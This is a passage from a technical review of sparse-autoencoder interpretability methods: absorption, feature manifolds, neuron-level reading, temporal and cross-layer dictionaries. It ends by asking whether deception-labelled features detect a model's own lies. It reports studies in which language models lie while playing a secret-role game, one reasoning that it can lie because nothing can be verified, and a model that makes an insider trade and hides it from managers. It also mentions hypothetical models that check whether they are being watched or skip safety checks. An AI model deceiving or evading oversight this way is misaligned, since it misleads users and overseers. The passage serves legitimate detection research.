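Absorption is a partial omission. The dictionary still encodes that "short" starts with S, but no single feature marks all the words that start with S. The dashboard doesn't show this, because the top examples for the general feature do all start with S. Absorption would also produce the low sensitivity that Tian and colleagues measured in some features with excellent interpretability scores.

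If the same thing happens with dishonesty, a general deception feature might fail to activate on phishing emails because a phishing feature activated instead. Chanin and colleagues raise deceptive behaviour as a case where such gaps would matter, but they tested only spelling.

### Why rare concepts come last

How permanent these gaps are is disputed. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, predict that an absorbed feature will come back if the dictionary grows large enough. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few "atoms", each with its own fixed direction, drawn from a very large set. They then prove that an SAE will recover atom i, provided that it allows the right number of active features and gets close to the lowest possible error, whenever

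pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

Here pᵢ is the share of texts in which the atom is present and m is the number of features in the dictionary. T(m) is the sum of these shares over atoms rarer than the m most common, and C is a constant that does not depend on m. As the dictionary grows, T(m) falls and rarer atoms meet the condition. Peng and colleagues call this the recovery principle.

Covering rarer concepts can require a much larger dictionary. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the tenth most common atom is a hundred times rarer than the most common, and T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m. Extending the guarantee to a concept that is a hundred times rarer then requires a dictionary a hundred times larger. The guarantee is conservative, though, and in simulations SAEs recovered many more atoms than it covers.

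To test the theory, they trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 features on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in a 4,096-feature dictionary had a close match in each of the five larger ones, and features that were active on more texts were more likely to have such matches. This is evidence against the view that larger dictionaries only split the same concepts into smaller pieces.

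They also followed a feature for words beginning with "a". In the smallest dictionary, it was active on 88% to 100% of the words beginning with each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 features, the best match was still active on all the "ah" words but on only 24% to 39% of each of the other groups. With 131,072, the best match was active on at least 93% of every group. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use as many active features as the largest one. Peng and colleagues therefore attribute the dip to overly strict sparsity settings, and they think Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had this problem too.

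Chanin and colleagues are less optimistic. They found more absorption with 65,000 features than with 16,000, and do not expect tuning the size or sparsity to solve the problem. Both findings could hold if the dictionaries they tested were still too small or too sparse, even with 65,000 features. But Peng and colleagues studied embedding models and left the residual stream for future work, so the missing features may not return in a chatbot.

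If the recovery principle carries over, the concepts that are rare in an SAE's training text should be the ones missing from its dictionary. This is an inference, because the theorem guarantees that common atoms are recovered but does not prove that rare ones are left out. The inference agrees with the finding in Claude 3 Sonnet that a concept's chance of having its own feature depended on how often it appeared in the training text.

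A dictionary trained on web text could easily have a feature for stories about betrayal and none for a model's own deception, because such stories are common in web text and situations in which a model hides something from its user are rare. Training the dictionary on conversations in which models deceive their users might help. The choice of text evidently matters, since dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared only 26% to 59% of their features in the experiments on embedding models.

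### One curve, many features

So far, each concept has had one direction, but some concepts seem to need several. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) shows that Mistral 7B, an open model, places the days of the week at the corners of a heptagon, in calendar order. This circular arrangement takes two dimensions, and an SAE can only describe it by splitting it across several features.

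If the seven days lie at equal distances around a circle of radius one, with Monday on the right, a dictionary could cover the whole circle with four features, pointing right, left, up and down. It needs four because feature values cannot be negative. Tuesday, 51 degrees round from Monday, would have values of about 0.62 and 0.78, which add up to a sparsity penalty of 1.4. With one feature for each day, Tuesday would need only a single feature at a value of 1, for a penalty of 1. Training therefore favours the seven features if the dictionary has room for them. A reader would find seven dashboards, each with sentences that mention one day, and nothing to show that the days form a circle.

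For weekdays this may be a small loss. The 2024 paper reports some evidence that the positions between the days also mean something, because "very early on Tuesday" lies slightly towards Monday and "very late on Tuesday" towards Wednesday. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced these shifts but doubt this interpretation. In Llama 3.1 8B, stating the time of day moved the activation by at most 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", moved the activation about as much as the time of day did.

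Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these positions. They gave it sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation along the circle, up to halfway to the next day. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. In text from the web, the activations formed seven clusters with little in between, after the researchers subtracted the shift that each context gave to all seven days. The model seems to have seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a circle, and seven features describe those states reasonably well.

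Some quantities are harder to split into separate features without losing information. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens and cannot see the layout, so it has to count the characters since the last line break, infer the width from earlier lines, and work out whether the next word fits. In one example, the current line has 42 characters and the limit is 50, so "tin" fits but "aluminum" does not.

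The researchers averaged the activations at each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages follow a twisting curve. Six dimensions account for 95% of its variance. In a dictionary of 10 million features, ten features divide the curve into overlapping stretches. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Together, the ten features closely reconstruct the curve.

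The model does use this curve. Removing the dimensions that contain it made predictions substantially worse only where the next token should have been a line break. Replacing the count in the six dimensions with the average for a different count changed the model's prediction about whether to break the line.

The dashboard for one of these features would probably be baffling. Its top examples could come from court rulings, emails or source code, and the highlighted words would have nothing in common except that they end about 45 characters into a line. To label the feature correctly, a labelling model would have to recognize that it tracks character count. Even ten correct labels would leave out how the model uses the count. Attention heads rotate the curve for the current count relative to a similar curve for the line width, so that the two line up when the line is a certain distance from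 full. Other features represent the result, the number of characters remaining, but none of them shows the rotation.

Still, the features led to the discovery. Gurnee and colleagues had first tried probes and interventions alone and made little progress. They then noticed two position features in an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced which others on one prompt. Because they now knew which quantity to look for, they could search for more by averaging every feature's activation at each character count. They call the burden of putting such pieces back together a "complexity tax".

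Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, suggest that this fragmentation is normal. (A manifold here is a curve or curved surface on which a concept's values lie.) They trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and examined concepts such as years, colours, temperatures and weekdays. Ideally, a small fixed group of features would cover each concept, about as many as the concept has dimensions. None of the SAEs achieved this. Years, for example, were split between features for decades and features for the last digit, which activate once every ten years.

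To regroup features that represent parts of the same concept, Bhalla and colleagues looked at which features tend to be active together and which tend to exclude each other. An SAE may use one feature for Monday and another for Tuesday, and these rarely occur on the same token, which is a clue that they belong together. This method grouped the features for colours, days and temperatures much better than comparing their directions did. It also revealed a structure they had not known about that tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They call the method a workaround because many features belong to several concepts at once, which blurs the groups.

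An SAE can keep lowering its error by dividing a common curve into ever smaller stretches, and *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) raises the possibility that it does this instead of learning rarer features. A dictionary might then have dozens of features for dates and none for something that occurs once in a million tokens.

### When the obvious features are only part of the code

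Features that clearly match a task may still account for only a small part of how the model performs it. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 features on the activations at the last token. For each of the 16 names in the experiment, at least one feature was strongly active when that name was the right answer and only weakly active when it was the wrong one.

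On their dashboards, these features would appear to choose the answer. Ablating one of them lowered the model's preference for its name by an average of 0.67, from about 3.7. When Munigety ablated fifteen of them together, the average preference was still 3.3, and the model answered 98.4% of the prompts correctly. The fifteen features accounted for 31% of the variance in the activation, compared with 99.7% for the whole dictionary.

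The main result is weaker than it appears. Each feature mainly affects prompts where its own name is the answer, so removing fifteen probably takes away only one or two relevant features from most prompts. Removing fifteen features that all support "Mary" would be a better test. The SAE was also tiny and was trained on 2,000 sentences built from templates.

The most striking features tended to have the smallest effects, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on dashboards. Among the ten features that Munigety examined in detail, the correlation between a feature's selectivity for its name and the size of its effect was −0.56. The feature for "Sid" was over 300 times as active when Sid was the answer as when he was not, but it had one of the smallest effects. When Munigety reworded the sentences, the features remained active, but ablating them had less than half the effect. For names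 that were not in the training sentences, quite different features were the most active.

This dictionary rebuilt almost the whole activation, but the set of features a person would have picked out from it was incomplete. Someone who read only the pages for those features would have found real contributors to the answer and could easily have mistaken them for the whole mechanism.

### Features of the activations, or of the model?

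Some interpretability researchers think the problem is the goal of reconstructing activations. They argue that a method with this goal finds features of the activations, which may differ from the features of the model, meaning those its later layers use.

Suppose a layer represents the language of an invoice (English or German) and its status (paid or overdue), and later layers read the two facts separately. An SAE with four features could learn "English", "German", "paid" and "overdue", and use two of them on each invoice. It could also learn the four combinations and use only one on each invoice. Training favours the combinations because they are sparser. The dictionary then has one feature for overdue German invoices and another for overdue English ones, but none for overdue invoices in general, although later layers read that fact separately from the language.

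An SAE can also leave out a quantity that the model computes. Suppose a layer uses ten neurons to compute the square of a number, and later layers read just one combination of the ten. The SAE is trained only on the neurons' activity, which doesn't show which combination later layers read, so its features may well divide that activity in some other way. It may also use features to represent patterns in the text that the model doesn't use.

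These examples are invented, but the spelling experiment is a real case that fits the argument. Gemma's later layers seem to use one "starts with S" direction, which the dictionary had divided between a general feature and features for single words. The experiments on embedding models show that different training runs find many of the same features, but this could be true even if the model didn't use them, so it does not refute the argument. The line-breaking features are better evidence against the argument, since they track a quantity that the model demonstrably uses.

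The natural remedy is to use information about later layers, or the model's weights, when choosing features. Another option is to do without a learned dictionary.

### The case for reading neurons instead

Researchers at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, now argue that the field gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) proposes, as a working hypothesis, that networks were never as tangled as superposition implies. Cammarata helped find some of the original evidence for superposition, in an image model called InceptionV1, and now thinks he and his colleagues misread it. Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after he retrained it with newer design features, keeping the size and training data the same.

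The essay reports a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B that counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these sets of activations had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Many of the apparent oddities came from neurons whose job had spread to related things during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

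*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) offers more systematic evidence from another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The researchers then had AI agents write descriptions of neurons from experiments. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Its predictions of the neuron's strong activations were good enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Three of the researchers also worked on the study by Bhalla and colleagues, which proposed curves and surfaces as the units to interpret.

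Unlike a sparse dictionary, a list of all the neurons in an MLP is complete, so it has no reconstruction error, no absorption and no rare concepts left out. If a computation in the MLPs goes unnoticed, the cause must be a bad description or a failed search. But the list doesn't cover the attention blocks, where Claude 3.5 Haiku compares the current line's character count with the line width.

The Goodfire results also don't settle the hardest cases. Distinguishing a neuron's passages from random text is an easy test that a broad description can pass, as the example of the word "stop" showed. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions. Even if every neuron had one clear function, a plan that involved thousands of them might be no easier to read than a program is from an accurate description of each transistor. A small rise in average loss is also little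 reassurance about rare computations. If a model checked on only one token in a million whether it was being watched, losing that check entirely would barely change the average.

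## What is lost when each token and each layer is read on its own?

Suppose a user tells a model early in a long session that the database it is working on is only a copy. Six thousand tokens later, the user writes "delete the customer table", and the model does it at once. With a live database, it would have asked for confirmation first. An investigator who opened the feature dashboards for this session might see something like this (the labels are invented):

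| Token | Labels of the most active features | What the investigator wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| "copy", early message | duplicates; backups | Does the model link this to the database? |
| "database", early message | databases; software | Does it store the fact here? |
| "delete", later request | deletion commands; instructions | Does it treat the deletion as harmless? |
| "table", later request | database tables | Does it connect the table with the copy? |
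| First token of the reply | start of a reply; agreement | Did the early message affect the decision? |

Every label could be correct, and a feature for harmless actions might even be active on "delete", a little further down the list. But the feature's page wouldn't show that it was active because of a word 6,000 tokens earlier. Neuronpedia's example passages are also too short to contain both the fact and the request.

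Attention can carry information from the early message to the "delete" token, where an SAE can detect it. But reading one token at a time hides where that information came from and how long it lasted. It may also affect which features an SAE learns.

### Tokens as independent samples

The SAE loss adds up separate terms for separate tokens, so putting the tokens in a different order would not change it. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, express this as an assumption about probability. Minimising the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty amounts to finding the most probable feature values under some prior. Since the penalty is a sum over tokens, the prior is a product:

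P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ Πₜ exp(−λR(zₜ))

Here zₜ is the list of feature values at token t, and R is the sparsity penalty. Under this prior, the features at one token are independent of those at the next, and the expected number of active features is the same at every position.

A model's activations at different tokens are related. When Lubana and colleagues ran two open models on text from the Pile, the number of dimensions needed to describe the activations rose steadily with position in the text. Combinations of the preceding 500 activations accounted for up to 80% of the variance in the current one. By comparison, 500 random directions would account for about 22% of the variance in a random activation in Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions.

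A wrong prior may do little harm, though. The penalty is the same whether one feature stays active for twenty tokens or a different feature is active on each, so the loss neither favors nor discourages persistence. Finding out whether SAEs miss persistent content therefore requires measurement.

Lubana and colleagues split the activations of Gemma 2 2B into a slowly changing part and a quickly changing part with equal energy. They compared each part with the features of three kinds of SAE, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The SAEs scored 0.54 with the fast part and 0.35 to 0.37 with the slow part, so they capture some lasting content but mostly capture what changes from token to token.

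*Priors in Time* proposes an alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, which uses a small attention layer to predict as much of each activation as it can from earlier ones, then describes the remainder with sparse features. The predictable part scored 0.75 with the slow part of the activations and 0.18 with the fast part. This difference is partly a result of the method, since averaging over earlier activations tends to produce something that changes slowly.

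Tests on ambiguous sentences are more informative. In "The old man the boat", "man" is a verb, but readers first take it for a noun. Ordinary SAE features grouped the words by the misleading reading, while the predictable part grouped them by the correct one. In another test, the model read random walks through an invented network of everyday words and learned which words could follow which. Editing the predictable part changed the model's next-word predictions in the right way for four of the nine words, while editing the other codes worked for none.

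The predictable part, which contains the context, has no dashboard. Because it is not sparse, the researchers study it through similarity maps and plots, which can show where one event in a story ends and the next begins. They make ordinary feature pages only for the remainder. An investigator could see that the database session has distinct phases without finding a label that identifies the database as a copy. The method worked best in middle layers. In a late layer of Llama, the predictable part no longer dominated, and Lubana and colleagues suggest that ordinary SAEs may suit such layers better.

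### Training some features to persist

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the sparse features and change the training. They set aside 20% of the dictionary for high-level features, which must rebuild the activation as well as they can on their own. The other 80% supply what is left over. An extra loss then applies to the high-level features alone. Its main term, for a token t, is

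−log [ exp(s(zₜ, zₜ₋₁)) / Σⱼ exp(s(zₜ, zₜ₋₁⁽ʲ⁾)) ]

where z is now the list of high-level feature values and s is the cosine similarity. The sum runs over the token's own predecessor and tokens from the other samples in the batch. Suppose there is only one other sample. If the similarity is 0.9 with the token's own predecessor and 0.1 with the other token, the loss is 0.37. If it is 0.1 with both, the loss is 0.69. Training therefore favours features that stay much the same from one token to the next but differ between texts. Without the comparison between texts, the features could satisfy the loss by never changing at all.

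The researchers tested the result with probes on exam questions. They used the subject of a question as the semantic label, the question a token came from as the contextual label, and the token's part of speech as the syntactic label. Probes identified the subject and the question more accurately from temporal SAEs than from two ordinary SAE designs, with little or no loss of accuracy on parts of speech.

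The gain depends on the form of the extra loss. In Pythia-160m, a small open model, Bhalla and colleagues tried a plain penalty on changes between neighbouring tokens instead. When probes could use only five features, performance fell by 0.07 for the subject and 0.10 for the question, and rose by 0.01 for parts of speech. Comparing each token with a random one from the preceding 24 or so, rather than with its neighbour, raised performance by 0.11 for the question but lowered it by 0.10 for parts of speech.

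Temporal SAEs reconstruct activations almost as well as ordinary SAEs. In Gemma 2 2B, they explained 75% of the variance, compared with 75% and 76% for the ordinary designs, and their labels scored equally well. Their features as a whole were hardly any smoother over a text than those of the other SAEs. The high-level features changed less from token to token and the rest changed more, so the new loss seems mainly to separate lasting content from passing content.

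Sorting can still be useful. Bhalla and colleagues compared the responses that human raters had chosen and rejected in a safety dataset from Anthropic. The features that differed most included the expected "crime and malicious activities", but also "transition words and phrases". The second feature led them to a flaw in the data, which was that rejected responses averaged 49 tokens and chosen ones 38. The same comparison with an ordinary dictionary produced features such as "specific bicycle components".

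But the subject of an exam question is an easy abstraction, and a temporal SAE might still fail on the database session. It could learn a feature for "this is a copy" if the model keeps that fact active at every token. The model may instead leave the fact at the early position and fetch it only when it reaches "delete". Then there is no persistent feature to learn, and the investigator has to examine how the model fetches the fact.

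### Why attention looked where it did

Each attention block has several attention heads, which fetch information from earlier positions. A head compares the current position (the query) with each earlier position (a key) and gives each pair a score. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, then copies content from the earlier positions in proportion to their weights. Feature lists can describe the content at both positions in a pair, but they don't explain why the pair got its score.

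Attribution graphs at first had the same gap. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built their graphs with the attention weights held fixed, so the graphs showed what information moved between tokens but not why. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced its answer, "B", back to the "B" in the list of options but left out the step where the model picked that option. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in cases like this.

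Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill the gap by splitting the score into pairs of features. Before the conversion to weights, a head's score is

score = x_qᵀ W x_k

where x_q and x_k are the activations at the query and key positions and W is a matrix that belongs to the head. They replace each activation with its SAE reconstruction plus the error and multiply out:

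score = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ (dᵢᵀ W dⱼ) + terms for constants and errors

Here fᵢ and gⱼ are the values of features at the query and key positions, and dᵢ and dⱼ are their directions. If a "yellow" feature has a value of 2, a "banana" feature has a value of 3 and the bracket comes to 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. The researchers list the pairs by the size of their contributions. To find which heads are worth examining, they also calculate how much each head contributed to each link in the attribution graph.

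They used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers yes or no when asked whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads responds when the colour matches the object, and another responds when it doesn't. Pairing "yellow" with "banana" raises the first group's scores and lowers the second's, and "red" does the reverse. The first group then activates a feature for plausible properties, which leads to "Yes", and the second activates a feature for discordant statements, which leads to "No". They had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

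Interventions supported this account. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one only in the query input to these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. A dashboard could show the colour, the banana and the verdict, but not the comparison between the colour and the banana, because that takes place in the heads.

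The method could in principle show whether a head at "delete" attended to "copy" and which features were responsible. This would be slow work, because with a hundred active features at each end, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for a single pair of positions. The pairs also explain only the attention score, not the final weight, which depends on the scores of every other position as well. Error terms still hide part of the computation, too. In the question about the war, Kamath and colleagues found heads that attend to options with an active "correct answer" feature, but errors hid much of how that feature became active on "1945".

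Other Anthropic work changes the unit of analysis instead. An update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's online research journal, describes multitoken transcoders, which give each feature its own attention pattern. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool that does for attention heads roughly what dashboards do for features.

### Features spread over layers

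A feature can stay in the residual stream for many layers, and several layers may each contribute part of it. SAEs trained separately on each layer then learn duplicate copies of it. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical case in which two features combine into a third over five layers. Separate SAEs would need 13 features to describe this, though three should be enough.

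A crosscoder tries to find those three. It computes one set of feature values from all the layers together,

f = ReLU(Σₗ Wₗ xₗ + b)

and uses a separate decoder to rebuild each layer. In an 18-layer model, a crosscoder achieved a lower loss than separate SAEs with the same total number of features. But reaching any given loss took about twice as much computation. Most of its features were strongest in one layer and faded on either side, often gradually, and their directions tended to drift from layer to layer.

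Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, doubt that such features really combine information from many layers. They trained crosscoders on eight layers of four small open models and then blanked out the input from one layer at a time. If Sₗ is the average relative change in a feature's value when layer l is blank, its functional coherence is

c = Σₗ Sₗ / maxₗ Sₗ

which is 1 if the feature depends on a single layer and 8 if it depends on all of them equally. The average was about 2, although the features' decoder weights were spread almost evenly over the layers. A feature with a change of 0.8 for one layer and 0.1 for each of the others would score 1.9. This does not prove that the features stand for anything local, because neighbouring layers hold much of the same information and a feature might need to read only one of them.

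In the crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, counted 405 features that responded to a shared meaning and 6,624 that responded to surface patterns such as digits and punctuation. When Demou and colleagues tied the weights for different layers together and blanked out 5% of the layer inputs at random during training, the count of meaningful features rose to 3,319 and that of surface features fell to 4,153. They admit that GPT-4o-mini is not always reliable at telling the two apart.

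Gathering features across layers can also reduce accuracy. In Gemma 2 2B, the squared error was 1.58 for separate SAEs, 3.29 for the standard crosscoder and 2.07 for the improved one. In the other three models, the improved crosscoder's error was about the same as that of the separate SAEs, or lower.

The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues use a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the model's MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP output at that layer and every later one. This turns long chains of near-identical features into single steps. On a prompt about capital cities, ordinary transcoders produced a path of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer version merged. But the merging hid a loop in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened each other. If the model contains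 that loop, the simpler graph misrepresents how the model works.

The reconstruction error was 11.5% for an 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, even with 30 million features. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs with the features, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of their test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. The error can be much larger on unusual text. For a request for malware with scrambled capital letters, almost everything the graph showed on the scrambled words was error, so they could not trace the source of the model's refusal.

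### Long conversations and agents

These tools become unwieldy as the text grows. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has an average of 235 active features per token, or about 1.4 million activations over the 6,000 tokens between the two messages about the database. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) instead trains an SAE on the average activation over a whole conversation turn, so each turn gets a fixed number of features regardless of its length. A judge model rated these features as describing a turn's general character more completely than per-token features did. The turn-averaged features also made attribution graphs much simpler.

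Averaging over a turn gives more weight to directions that stay active for longer. If a direction has a strength of 10 on 20 tokens of a 2,000-token turn and is absent from the rest, its average strength is only 0.1. An agent's brief decision to skip a safety check could easily disappear this way. Other designs use different units of time. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) learns features from chunks of text, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) learns a separate timescale for each feature, so there is no need to choose one for all of them in advance.

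Little published work yet applies any of these methods to agent transcripts, where an early fact can matter hours later. A direct test would take two long transcripts that differ only in one early sentence, such as one stating whether the database is a copy, and check whether the method can find that sentence from the model's activations when the model decides what to delete.

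## Do features labelled as deception activate when a model lies?

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet contained features for secrecy, manipulation and betrayal, but their dashboards could not show whether any of these features would activate if the model itself deceived someone. One way to find out is to get a model to lie and check whether such features activate, as DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) did with a party game in *The Secret Agenda*.

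### A game that rewards lying

The game is a version of Secret Hitler, in which each player's party is secret and the players try to work out who is on whose side. Three of the five players are Liberals, one is a Fascist and one is the Fascist Leader. If the players elect the Leader as president, the Fascists win immediately.

DeLeeuw and colleagues wrote a transcript of the first five rounds and had the model take over as the Leader in the sixth. The model is then a candidate for president, and two players demand to know whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but they also state that nobody can check and that the new president may pardon a lie. The model then writes its speech, and it is lying if it claims to be a Liberal.

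All 38 models lied at least once, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Renaming the parties Snails and Slugs made no difference to the six models that played that version. Some models planned the lie in their written reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, wrote that "since the system can't verify, you can lie". Some models did not lie in every trial. Grok 3 lied in only two of ten, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a version with parties called Truthers and Liars, admitted that it was on the Liars' side.

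Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, too few to estimate most of the lying rates. A model that lies 22% of the time would still lie in both of two trials about 5% of the time. The prompt also opens with "PLAY THIS GAME RUTHLESSLY TO WIN", so the lies were hardly spontaneous, as DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge. Neither problem matters much for testing the features, because the test only needs examples of lies. A more serious worry is that a model may represent a bluff in a game as playing a part rather than as deceiving anyone.

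### What the labelled features did

DeLeeuw and colleagues first used Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models. They searched the labels of a dictionary with about 16,000 features for words such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "falsehood". Of the five features they name, only one, for secrecy in interactions, activated reliably when the model lied. The other four stayed inactive in most of the lies. Their labels were about deception and betrayal, deception and manipulation, falsehoods in political speech, and misinformation in the news.

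The researchers then used a tool from Goodfire to steer Llama 3.3 70B, turning more than 100 features up or down, one after another, while the model played as leader of the Slugs. They had chosen the features by hand, many of them for labels about deception. The model kept claiming to be a Snail, even with the feature "tactical deception and misdirection methods" at its lowest and highest settings. By contrast, turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

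The bananas are not a very good comparison, because making a few words less likely is enough to keep a model off a topic. "I am a Snail" contains no words about deception, and the model could arrive at it in several ways, so it may still produce the sentence when one feature is turned down. A fairer comparison would be a feature that controls some other decision, such as whether to agree to a request.

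DeLeeuw and colleagues report three exceptions in an appendix. Suppressing three features at once occasionally stopped the lies but made the text much less coherent. Turning the feature labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" all the way up produced guilty confessions that resembled public apologies. Turning up "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it had otherwise been honest. So at least one feature labelled as deception-related could cause lying, although turning such features down did not prevent it.

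The last experiment had a more positive result. Its 149 prompts recombined material from an earlier study in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader, used inside information and hid this from its managers. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model refused most of the prompts but made the illegal trade on others. DeLeeuw and colleagues averaged each SAE feature's activation separately for trades and refusals, and their plots clearly separate the two groups. They conclude that unlabelled activations, taken together, contain a signal that the labelled deception features miss.

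That signal may have little to do with ethics, let alone deception. The features that separated the groups best were labelled "Quantity fields in structured data", "Securities market regulation", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". These could reflect differences in wording between the prompts or, if the activations covered the responses too, the presence of an order in a trade but not in a refusal. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model also separated the groups, although the trades and refusals seem to have come only from the larger model. Insider trading is also not itself a lie. In the original study, the lie came afterwards, in the report to the managers.

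### What the inactive features show

Any of the three failures could explain why the four Gemma features were inactive. A dictionary of 16,000 features might have none for strategic lying, which would be an omission. The feature labelled "deception and betrayal" might really respond to stories about adultery, which would be a misdescription. Or the dictionary might contain a good feature for lying under a label with none of the keywords, which would combine a misdescription with a search failure. In the game, DeLeeuw and colleagues looked only at features that their keywords had found, so their result is evidence against searching labels for "deception" and weaker evidence about what the dictionary contains.

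They also give no baseline. The secrecy feature was active during lies, but the whole prompt is about secret roles, so it might have been just as active during an honest speech. The obvious control is to run the same transcript with the model playing a Liberal, so that it would be telling the truth when it says "I am a Liberal".

With a hundred runs of each version, one could rank all 16,000 features by how differently they behave in the two. A feature that clearly separated lies from honest claims would need to be tested in other games, since it might respond only to the word "Fascist" in the model's instructions. If it passed that test, that would rule out an omission, and one could read its label to tell whether the label was wrong or the search had missed the feature. If no feature separated lies from honest claims but a probe on the raw activations did, that would point to an omission.

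### Reading about a lie and telling one

Part of the difficulty is that "deception" can be the subject of a text or something the model is doing. A model lies, in the sense that matters here, when it tells someone a thing that its own activations represent as false. The two need not go together:

| Text | Is deception the subject? | Is the model lying? |
|---|---|---|
| A news report about a convicted fraudster | Yes | No |
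| A villain's false promise, in a story the user asked for | Yes | No |
| "I am a Liberal", when the model is the Fascist Leader | No | Yes |
| "I am a Liberal", when the model is a Liberal | No | No |

Researchers usually build a dashboard by running the model on web text. This text is full of frauds, affairs and spies, but it contains no lies by the model under study, because the model is only reading it. The top-activating examples for a deception feature will therefore be passages about deception, or passages in which other people deceive, and the labelling model will describe those.

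Using transcripts of the model's own lies would solve only half of the problem. The last two rows of the table contain the same words and differ only in the role that the model received much earlier. If a genuine lying feature peaked on "I am a Liberal", a labelling model given only the words around the peak would have part of a campaign speech to work from. It might well label the feature "statements of political loyalty", and then someone searching for "deception" would not find it.

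This also weakens another piece of evidence from *The Secret Agenda*. The four features were also inactive on selected passages from the GPT-4 trading study, but in that test Gemma was only reading a lie that another model had told.

The distinction does not explain everything, because the rules of the game discuss deception at some length, and a feature for the subject should have activated at least while the model read them. If the four features were inactive even then, they failed to activate on text about deception and resemble the low-sensitivity features that Tian and colleagues found.

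### A case where steering worked

Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) had more success with steering in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a random string such as "xhf2l1jk", told it that the string had to stay hidden, and then asked for it. They counted a response as deceptive if it did not reveal the string.

To find features, which came from transcoders rather than SAEs, they started from words in the prompt such as "hidden" and "confidential" and followed the links in attribution graphs to the output. They kept the 112 features that changed whether the model revealed the string when steered. Then they took the ten that occurred most often in their 100 prompts and subtracted five times each feature's original value. The model then revealed the string on every prompt where it had previously withheld it.

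Two features, "secrets/confidentiality" and "Obscuring information", were enough to do this by themselves. Other pairs from the top ten did so 46% of the time on average.

This shows that features with such labels can control behaviour. But the behaviour was keeping a secret on request, which few people would call deception. Lim and colleagues had also traced the features from the words that told the model to keep the secret, so steering may just have cancelled that instruction. The Snails game includes no instruction to lie that steering could cancel, so the model has to work out for itself that lying would help it win.

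Steering in the other direction also produced odd results. When Lim and colleagues strengthened the ten features, the model withheld the string on 21% of the prompts where it had been revealing it, but revealed it on 50% of the prompts where it had been withholding it. Strong steering in either direction evidently disrupts secret-keeping, so disruption may also explain some of the 100% success.

### Is the information in the activations?

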